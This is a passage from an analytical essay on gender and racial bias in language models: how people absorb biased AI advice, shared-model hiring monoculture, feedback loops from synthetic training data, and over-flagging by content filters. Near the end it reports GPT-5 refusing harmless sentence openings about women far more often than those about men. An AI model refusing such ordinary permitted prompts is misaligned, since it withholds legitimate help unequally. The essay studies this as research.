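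People took on the model's bias to the same extent whichever group it favoured. This matters for the equal-treatment view, because a manager who relied on a model that favoured Black applicants would pass on that preference too.

The advice was unusually easy to follow because Wilson and colleagues had selected résumés of nearly equal quality, so participants could take it without choosing a clearly weaker candidate. A manager who could see that the software had passed over the best applicant might ignore it. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. However, hiring experience did not seem to affect how closely people followed the advice, and even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

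Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw the résumés, as they might in workplace bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that this led them to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it's too early to recommend the test as a safeguard.

Other studies show that a person and a biased system can also correct each other. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment by Andi Peng and colleagues in which people guessed someone's occupation from a short biography. People who saw a neural network's suggestions gave less gender-biased answers than the network or people working alone, but those who saw suggestions from a simpler system that only counted words gave more biased answers than that system or people working alone. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied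 real decisions about which calls to a child welfare service to investigate, and found that a model's recommendations narrowed the gap between white and Black children. Neither study tested a chatbot, but the results suggest that auditing a model alone isn't enough to predict what its users will decide.

### After the advice stops

People who follow biased advice may only be deferring to it. To find out whether they have learned the bias, researchers have to look at judgments they make without help. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

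In the main task, people saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sad. The first 50 participants answered "sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and favoring the more common answer improved its predictions. New participants then worked with the network for 300 rounds, always answering before they saw its answer. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before working with the network and 61% of the time in the last block of rounds.

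These were their own first answers, so they had picked up the bias rather than just deferring to the network. People who worked with human partners showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot report similar learning with a widely used text-to-image system. In the main experiment, however, the network gave its answer after every round, so the results show that people learned the bias during the collaboration, but not whether the bias lasted afterwards.

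In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants sorted images in an invented medical diagnosis task, and those who had worked with a biased system made the same kind of error when they later worked alone. By contrast, in an experiment on rental prices that Baumler and Daumé describe, explanations from a biased system led people to bid less fairly on houses with Black hosts, but the effect disappeared when the suggestions stopped. One possible reason for the difference is that people had no views about the invented disease and so learned whatever rule the system used, whereas they already had views about race and returned to them.

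It is also unclear whether people trust biased text more because a machine wrote it. The argument that generated text can demean a group depends partly on this. Glickman and Sharot found that people picked up less of the network's bias when they thought the network was another person. But Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, found no such effect for statements about gender. They showed 122 Spanish speakers claims from Google's autocomplete, such as "men suppress their feelings", mixed with factual statements written by people. Telling participants that some of the material came from AI did not change how much they agreed with the biased claims, and the median answer was neutral either way.

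The two results are compatible if people expect a machine to be good at judging faces but not at understanding men. Serrano and colleagues also didn't say which statements came from AI, so their label was weak. Their study tested the effect of the label, not of exposure to the claims, so it doesn't show whether repeated exposure would change anyone's mind.

### Members of the group

A woman who reads weak descriptions of women may come to expect less of herself. Under Chien and Danks's proposed account, this would be a harm even if no employer saw the text. None of the experiments above measured this effect, and most asked what people thought of someone else. Hossain and colleagues' study included only 34 women, too few to compare women's essays with men's.

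Studies of career advice provide indirect evidence. Baumler and Daumé cite several in which people preferred college and career recommendations that followed gender stereotypes to ones that developers had adjusted to remove the stereotypes. In one study, the preference was stronger among women. Someone with the accuracy view could reply that the stereotypical recommendations matched what these women wanted, and that a good adviser should take this into account. On the structural view, earlier stereotypes may have shaped what they wanted. We can't decide between these explanations by measuring preferences alone. A study would have to follow women long enough to see whether different advice led them into different careers, and whether they were glad of it.

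Biased text probably affects children more than adults, since children have less experience to compare a story with. Baumler and Daumé quote research on children's books which concluded that gender stereotypes in reading material affect how children see themselves and their "potential for achievement". People wrote those books, but generated stories would probably have a similar effect, since a child is unlikely to care how a story was produced.

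People may also suffer when readers suspect them of using AI. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* (2026) argues that readers will tend to see AI use as normal when advantaged people do it, and as a cover for incompetence when marginalized people do. If this is right, a Black student could get less credit for a good essay even if the model's wording was fair or the student never used a model. This is a prediction from older research on stereotypes, and researchers could easily test it by putting different names on the same essay.

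### Ordinary models and a decisive test

In most of these experiments, the researchers made the system biased on purpose. The advice in Allan and colleagues' experiment was stereotypical for every face, and Hossain and colleagues told their assistant to steer people. A deployed model may have much less bias to pass on. Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues found no gender bias in German students' peer reviews after the students had used an AI assistant. This was probably because the assistant's suggestions weren't measurably biased either.

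The difference is greatest in hiring. Wilson and colleagues based their moderate condition on real models that match résumés to jobs by similarity. Recent chatbots, however, showed racial gaps of about 3 points or less in Gao and colleagues' audit, usually in favour of Black applicants. If people copy a model's preferences about as closely as they did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, a 1-point tilt in the model would tilt shortlists by roughly 1 point. That would be unfair to some applicants, but far smaller than the gap between 95% and 55%.

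Still, a model can affect decisions without special instructions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of their source material in about 26% of cases, and that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original. The study was about products, but care managers and employers read summaries of people. The strongest evidence about people remains Bohren and colleagues' experiment with reference letters, because the model wrote weaker letters for women without being told to.

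A field study could test all four kinds of effect at once. Suppose a large employer already gives its managers an AI assistant for writing performance reviews, and an audit finds that it describes men and women differently. The employer could randomly assign some offices to keep the existing version and others to use one that describes equal work the same way for both. Nobody would get a more biased tool than they have now, so the study would avoid the ethical problem of deliberately exposing people to bias in decisions that matter.

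After a year, the researchers would compare the promotion and pay gaps between men and women in the two sets of offices. To measure the effect on women themselves, they would also ask staff about their ambitions and record who applied for promotion. Then they would have managers write without the assistant for a month. If managers who had used the biased version still described women in weaker terms than the other managers did, they would have learned to do so from the assistant. The assistant would have changed only the documents if the difference disappeared immediately.

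The effects would probably be far smaller than those in the laboratory. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and more if they assigned whole offices to groups instead of individuals. Some companies are that large, and employers sometimes agree to recruitment experiments. In *Better Together* (2025), for example, finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. A study of bias would need similar access for much longer, and a company willing to risk finding that its software had held women back.

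## Do small biases add up across systems and over time?

Suppose that ten employers screen applicants with language models, and that each model rejects 51% of women and 49% of equally qualified men. If the models decide independently, about 0.12% of women and 0.08% of men who apply to all ten employers are rejected by all of them (0.51¹⁰ and 0.49¹⁰). If all ten employers use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, those rates rise to 51% and 49%. The bias in each decision is the same in both cases, but the gap between the women's and men's rates of rejection by all ten employers grows from 0.04 to 2 percentage points, while the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls from about 1.5 to 1.04.

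A small bias could become systemic because many decision-makers share a model. It could also grow over time if developers train new models on text that older, biased models generated.

### Shared models and repeated rejection

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farming, where one disease can ruin every harvest if all the farms grow the same crop. They proved that monoculture can do damage even without such a shock. Firms that share an algorithm may make worse hires overall than if each used its own, less accurate method, because separate methods bring more information to the market.

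In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) focused more on the applicants. They extended the term to systems that are merely similar, for example because they share training data. They called the harm that might follow outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. Human employers often agree too, but their biases vary. In Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with fictitious applications, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so a Black applicant could do better by applying elsewhere.

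Their measure of homogenization compares two rates:

H = share of people whom every decision-maker rejects ÷ share expected if the decisions were independent

If two firms each reject half of their applicants and decide independently, both would reject 25% of applicants. If the actual share is 25%, H is 1. If both firms use the same algorithm, the share is 50% and H is 2. With three such firms, H would be 4 (50% divided by 12.5%), even though the share rejected by every firm would still be 50%. H is therefore only comparable between markets with the same number of firms.

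A second version of the measure uses each group's average rejection rate instead of individual outcomes. A small bias barely changes it. If two firms each reject 51% of women and 49% of men, and there are equal numbers of women and men, the group version of H is 1.0004. Counting only the worst-off group raises it to 1.04.

On three standard datasets for testing fairness, systems trained on the same data produced more homogeneous outcomes, and the effects were generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. The results were mixed for foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, so two companies that build on the same language model won't necessarily reject the same people. Adding a simple classifier to an unchanged model gave more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the whole model.

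### Rejections across real employers

The best data on actual job seekers come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with short computer games. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to recognize people who play like the employer's current staff. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

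Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 below which American regulators may suspect disparate impact. But regulators are supposed to judge each job separately, and the gap was much larger in some jobs. The researchers found that 10.6% of the positions with enough data fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions had received 26% of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only applicants who reported their race, about 40% of the total.

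Many applicants were also not recommended for any position, including 10% of those who applied to four and 4% of those who applied to ten. The average rejection rate per position was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, these shares would have been roughly 3% and under 0.02%. One reason for the gap is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone for most of a year.

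Bommasani and Bana's team thinks this pattern is distinctive to centralized screening, because the rejections in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment matched the independent rate almost exactly. I don't find the comparison convincing. The fictitious résumés in that experiment were meant to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and ten human recruiters working separately would also all tend to reject the weakest. The team acknowledges that it had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

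They also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations. But people rarely apply to hundreds of jobs. In a simulation of somewhat wider job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Errors that language models share

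The pymetrics models aren't language models, and an employer who buys a chatbot can choose among several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety this choice provides by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On a harder test with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

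Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this still holds, employers who all switch to the best available models may end up with less variety in their errors than before.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random, and 75% if all the firms had used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

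In the same study, monoculture also had benefits. When each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates received many offers and could choose among them. Sending out more applications also mattered less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. This would help people with little time to apply for jobs, which should carry some weight on the structural view.

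Shared mistakes on a quiz don't establish that models share prejudices, but the studies described earlier give more direct evidence that they do. Most of the recent models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit leaned the same way on race, and at least one stereotype appeared in all 23 models in *StereoTales*.

### How much agreement is too much

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect. Suppose two models each answer half the questions on a test correctly. If their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on half the questions. But if half the questions are easy, with each model having a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, the two models will match on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), even if their results are otherwise independent.

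Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the data that Kim and colleagues had used. Their baseline comes from the theory of educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Once the baseline included d, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

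This doesn't mean that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method records the question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this problem in their own analysis, where OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analysed alone and the correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong answer that every model tends to choose counts as difficult to avoid, though it is much the same as a shared error. They prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

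In hiring, an applicant whom models tend to reject is the counterpart of a hard question. If analysts adjust for everything that makes rejection likely, including a dialect or a foreign degree, they will mistake a prejudice the models share for a fact about the applicant. But without any adjustment, they will count ten sensible rejections of an unqualified person as monoculture. For discrimination, the natural baseline is how the same models treat equally qualified people from other groups. Using it requires choosing a standard for "equally qualified", which Bohren, Hull and Imas call the reference qualification.

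### Does a shared model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture does not exclude more people. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of candidates end up without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. The runner-up at one firm may be the best remaining candidate at the next. My example at the start of this section ignored this by letting every employer accept anyone who met a set standard, which amounts to assuming that there are more jobs when employers use different models.

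They illustrate the point with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms. Firm 1 hires its favourite, and Firm 2 then hires its favourite of the remaining two. All rankings are equally likely.

One shared algorithm can produce six rankings. Two of them, A-B-C and B-A-C, leave C without a job, so the chance of that is 2 in 6.

With two algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C can miss out in two ways:

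- Firm 1 ranks A first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 prefers B to C (3 rankings), which gives 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 prefers A to C (3 rankings), which gives another 6.

The chance is 12 in 36, which is also one in three. C may feel more hopeful after Firm 1 rejects C if Firm 2 uses a different algorithm, but the overall odds are no better.

A critic could reply that the danger of a shared algorithm is to groups. Suppose 90 firms with one job each choose among 100 candidates, ten of whom belong to a minority. One algorithm is much more likely to rank all ten at the bottom than 90 different algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. A candidate whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets no job if each algorithm has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, every set of ten candidates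 is equally likely to be left without jobs, whether the firms share one algorithm or use 90 different ones.

If we do know something about the algorithms, the answer depends on what we know. Consider two men, Adam and Carl, and two women, Beth and Dana, who are competing for two jobs. Suppose first that every available algorithm ranks either both women or both men last. A shared algorithm will always shut out one sex, while two algorithms with opposite biases would hire one man and one woman. Hedden and Raghavan concede this case, in which every algorithm is extremely biased against some group.

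Now suppose that no algorithm is that biased. Firm 1's algorithm ranks the applicants Adam, Beth, Carl, Dana, and Firm 2's ranks them Carl, Dana, Adam, Beth. If both firms used the same algorithm, they would hire one man and one woman. Because they use different algorithms, they hire Adam and Carl, and neither woman gets a job. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others.

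They also consider whether a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year. It might, but separate algorithms might too. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and Firm 2 ranks them C-B-A, B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again, whereas reversing a shared ranking would have given someone new a job. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to examine.

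Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, for Hedden and Raghavan, is that it discourages experiment. If the first few recruiters happen to ignore a candidate, a platform may stop showing that person to anyone, and the mistake may go unnoticed. In their simulations, decision-makers who always picked whatever looked best were more likely to identify the better of two options if they worked in separate groups than if they pooled their information. The lack of experiment could matter most for candidates from groups that employers know little about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was uncertain chose a more diverse set than algorithms that ranked people by estimated quality alone.

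### Whether language models resemble the conceded case

In hiring, current language models don't look much like the case that Hedden and Raghavan concede. That case requires algorithms that rank every member of a group last, and the racial gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit were about 3 points or less. It also requires the algorithms to be biased against different groups, because a second algorithm with the same bias as the first would help nobody. If models share a bias, employers can't remove it by using a variety of them. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm could average many firms' estimates, and this worked best in their simulations. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ between estimates, so a shared bias would remain.

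When companies train on the same data, all of their models may lack evidence about a very small group. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a qualified group so rare that it may be missing from the training data. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that makes up one in 10,000 people and a sample of 10,000, that is about 37%. If ten companies share the sample, there is a 37% chance that none of their models has any evidence about the group. If each company collects its own random sample of 10,000, the chance that all ten miss the group is about 0.005%. Retraining on the same data doesn't help, but tripling the shared sample would reduce the 37% to 5%.

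Language models learn from so much text that few groups can be missing altogether, but a group might be almost absent from the examples that matter for a particular judgment. For example, the training text might include very few résumés that list qualifications from a small country. Every model could then undervalue those qualifications for the same reason.

The argument about fixed jobs also applies to much less of what language models do than it may seem. If Kelly doesn't get a job, somebody else does. But there is no fixed supply of correct answers, useful feedback on essays or respectful portrayals, so one person's bad answer doesn't give anyone else a better one. If every chatbot misunderstands Nigerian Pidgin, more people get bad answers than if only one does, and Pidgin speakers gain nothing by switching chatbots. A reference letter is a mixed case. Ten employers with ten different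 screening tools may all read the same weak letter about Kelly, so the same error affects all her applications. Someone will still get each job, but the letter makes Kelly less likely to get it.

### Generated text as training data

Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in 2021 that biased text could end up in the training data of later models. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) describes a similar loop in which a biased sentencing system makes some people more likely to reoffend, and their new offences become data for the next system. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot make the general claim in the title of their 2024 conference paper, *Fairness feedback loops: Training on synthetic data amplifies bias*, where synthetic data means data generated by a model.

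*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why bias might grow when models are trained on text from earlier models. Majority views crowd out rarer ones in that text, so the new model may learn an exaggerated version of the earlier models' biases. The risk is greater when developers generate text specifically for training, because they produce it in bulk and train on it directly.

Whether the bias keeps growing depends on how much human writing remains in the mix. Let h be the gap between two groups in human writing and b the gap in the current training text. If models write a share s of the next training text and multiply the gap by a, then:

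Next gap = (1 − s) × h + s × a × b

The table shows what happens to a gap of 10 points under made-up values.

| Share written by models | What models do to the gap | After one round | After three rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Exaggerate it by 20% | 11.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| 90% | Exaggerate it by 20% | 11.8 | 15.8 | Keeps growing |
| 50% | Copy it exactly | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
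| 50% | Halve it | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

In this simple model, the gap grows without limit only if s × a is greater than 1. Otherwise, the human writing limits the gap, which settles at a somewhat higher level if the loop exaggerates bias. A loop can also shrink the gap. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) reviews methods for constraining a model to generate fair data from unfair data. Developers can then use the fair data to train fairer models. The output of recent models may also unintentionally weaken an older bias if those models are biased in the opposite direction.

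Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human biographies from 28 professions. They had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so roughly half of the text was human-written. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. Some runs kept training the same model, while others started afresh each round and used the previous model only to write the data.

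The researchers then had each model identify people's professions from real biographies. The gap score in the table is higher when the model's success rate differs more between men and women in the same profession.

| Version | After human text only | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| Same model, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
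| Fresh model, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Fresh model, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in the first round in all four versions, and by the fifth it was still clearly higher than at the start in three. In the remaining version, it rose to 18.8 in round two and then fell almost to where it had started. That fall isn't very reassuring, because the model was getting worse overall. Its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test. A model that does the task badly may treat men and women more alike simply because it makes more mistakes with both.

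Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's other abilities visibly decline. The first round supports this, since general knowledge scores hardly changed. The later rounds are less clear. The gap in the "fresh model, seeded" version fell by more than 3 points between rounds two and three and then rose by more than 4, so differences of a few points may be noise. The share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the gender stereotype rose at first but ended below its starting level in both seeded versions. Training on human biographies had also raised the gap score, from 10.3 to 13.2, so a model can become more biased without synthetic text.

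The experiment is also harsher than ordinary training. Each round discarded the previous data, and the model learned from a narrow set of its own biographies. Proskurina and colleagues cite research on model collapse, in which models trained on each other's output gradually lose rare words and ideas. That research found that keeping enough human data can prevent or weaken the collapse. Large developers still have their human text and can filter what they add to it. The result is a good reason for them to measure bias each time they train on generated text, but we can't conclude from it whether bias in commercial models has grown this way.

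### A test of transmission to people

People can also return a model's errors to the training data by adopting them and repeating them in their own writing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that people adopt models' errors among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. The events did not concern social groups, but the study is a rare attempt to detect the influence of models outside a laboratory.

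Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who knew nothing and independently said "about 50%" every time would make nearly identical errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

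To test whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but both were also moving towards the truth. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that a model forecast 10 points above the community's earlier one was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points in the community's forecast, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

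The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size it observed. Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to copy a chatbot, since they were far more accurate than any of the three models. People who know less about a subject may defer to one more.

Before ChatGPT existed, people tended to be overoptimistic about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Five subjects are too few to be confident of that, and the later change in the correlation, to −0.28, was not statistically significant. But if the inference is right, a chatbot will often repeat the mistakes of forecasters who consult it for a second opinion, and they may become more confident in those mistakes without changing their forecasts.

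## Do corrections remove the harm or change its form?

Developers can correct a biased model by removing text from its training data, changing its behaviour in post-training, or having a second model block bad output. Users can ask the model to be fair, and anyone with access to its parameters can alter how it represents race or gender while it runs. Each method has reduced some measured bias, but some have also removed text about the people they were meant to protect, reversed a gap between groups, or turned correct answers into wrong ones.

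### Filters and guardrails

Before pre-training, developers run filters over web text and discard what the filters flag. A guardrail does a similar job after training. It is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe.

Three papers showed in 2021 that efforts to remove toxic language can hurt minorities. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that lists of banned words remove sex education material and, as Bender and colleagues had expected, harmless writing by queer people. Albert Xu and colleagues, and Johannes Welbl and colleagues, found that making models less toxic also made them worse at handling text by and about minority groups. This probably happens because abusive writers often use words like "gay", so a crude filter treats the word itself as a sign of abuse.

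An audit from June 2026 suggests that the problem persists, though it doesn't quite establish this. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters and three guardrails over English sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. To compare groups, they took the sentences that at least one filter had flagged and calculated what share of them each system flagged:

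| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
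| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Only one of the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues studied, the sexual word list, clearly over-flagged both women and transgender people, though they conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups.

A bigger problem is that the table covers only sentences the filters flagged. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people, and the filters flag 40 of the first and 80 of the second. If the sexual word list accounts for 30 of the 40 and 40 of the 80, a table like this one would show rates of 75% and 50%, even though the filters removed twice as many sentences about cisgender people. The table therefore shows why flagged sentences were flagged, not how likely a sentence about each group was to be flagged. The guardrails' rates have the same weakness,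 because MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard tend to agree with the sexual word list.

The most extreme figure is for Central Americans, with Llama Guard flagging 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Such a high rate suggests that many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as pornographic sites that sort videos by nationality. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how a guardrail treats news from Honduras.

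Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, including a sentence about a drag queen character modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages exaggerate how often the systems are wrong. The students were also sometimes very lenient. They recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might make sex workers less visible, but a developer could reasonably decide to exclude it.

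The filters also missed text that the guardrails classified as unsafe. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. A word list can't distinguish an insult from a memoir by the person insulted, so even a carefully chosen list will remove some harmless text and miss some harmful text.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

Companies seldom release the same model with and without post-training, which makes the effects of post-training hard to isolate. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) instead compared successive generations of OpenAI's models. They collected 450,000 completions of openings such as "Women can", "Men should not" and "Why are people so". There were five openings each for women, men and people, and each model completed every opening 2,000 times. The paper counts GPT-5 as two of its 15 models, once with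 and once without a one-line instruction to continue the sentence.

The worst content had disappeared by GPT-4. When the researchers grouped the completions by topic, they found 15 clusters in which "rape" or "raped" was among the most distinctive words. Fourteen came from GPT-2 and the first two GPT-3 models, and in each of these, completions about women were the largest group. The other, a small one, came from a later GPT-3 model, and none came from GPT-4 or GPT-5.

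Wyer and colleagues argue that much of the harm only changed its form. They call this "harm laundering", meaning that a correction seems to reduce one harm but turns it into another that the usual tests can't detect. The table gives some of their main measurements. The last column shows completions that a sexism classifier flagged but a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, rated as clean.

| Generation | Distinct topics, women / men | Ratio | Share in five largest topics, women / men | Flagged as sexist but not toxic, women / men |
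|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 153 / 168 | 0.91 | 17.1% / 14.2% | 22.0% / 7.4% |
| GPT-3 | 290 / 274 | 1.06 | 16.1% / 14.5% | 29.0% / 6.6% |
| GPT-4 | 110 / 190 | 0.58 | 43.7% / 40.1% | 5.5% / 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 219 / 245 | 0.89 | 44.2% / 32.5% | 0.4% / 0.0% (without the instruction) |

The paper's abstract highlights the fall in the ratio from 0.91 to 0.58, which means that GPT-4 wrote about a much narrower range of topics for women than for men. This finding holds for GPT-4 but isn't a lasting trend, since the ratio was back to 0.89 with GPT-5. GPT-4's completions about men also became far more concentrated in a few topics, which suggests that the model had become more repetitive in general.

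Toxicity classifiers miss a lot of sexism, but the last column shows that they miss it mostly in the old models, which is evidence against laundering. Human readers judged 62 of the completions on which the two classifiers disagreed, without knowing which model wrote them. They found 77% of those from GPT-2 and 69% of those from GPT-3 demeaning or stereotyping, compared with none from GPT-4 and 8% from GPT-5. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table gives a rough estimate of how many completions about women contain sexism that toxicity classifiers miss: 17% for GPT-2, 20% for GPT-3, zero for GPT-4 and 0.03% for GPT-5. The sample is tiny, and the sexism classifier could be missing things too, but a fall that large is hard to explain as sexism only changing form.

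Another classifier, REGARD, scores how negatively a text portrays a group. The gap between men and women on this measure tended to be larger in newer models (a rank correlation of 0.55 with release date, p = 0.034), while the gap in toxicity showed no such trend. The correlation uses only the size of the gap, and the direction changed from more negative portrayals of men in GPT-4 to more negative portrayals of women in GPT-5. The trend is therefore evidence of growing unequal treatment, but not of growing harm to women.

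In the paper's most striking example, GPT-5 without the instruction named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women. Wyer and colleagues say that the model reframed a women's disease as a men's issue. But the typical completion they print is a list of things the user might have wanted to know, including "Can men get HPV or breast cancer?" People do wonder about that, whereas hardly anyone wonders whether women can get breast cancer. The absence of cervical cancer from every topic cluster about women is more surprising, although the prompt could also explain the missing topics. The human readers who checked completions from the cluster about men found nothing wrong with any of them. Wyer and colleagues accept this and locate the harm in the overall pattern.

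This example shows the main weakness of bare sentence openings. GPT-2 continues "Women can" as a sentence, whereas GPT-5 may treat it as an unfinished request and ask what the user meant. The researchers had a good reason to use these openings, since GPT-2 can't follow instructions, but the oldest and newest models were partly doing different tasks as a result. Adding the one-line instruction changed GPT-5's results a great deal. For example, completions about women mentioned men more often than completions about men mentioned women, and the instruction reduced that difference from 40.9 percentage points to 8.8.

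Refusals complicate the comparison further. Without the instruction, GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the openings about women and 0.59% of those about men. It cited gender discrimination as the expected harm in 58% of its explanations for refusing the openings about women. Wyer and colleagues treat the refusals as laundering that begins before the model writes anything, and argue that the remaining completions understate the harm to women. But it's odd to count a refusal to finish "Why are women so" as a harm to women. Someone who holds the equal-treatment view would ask why men don't get the same protection.

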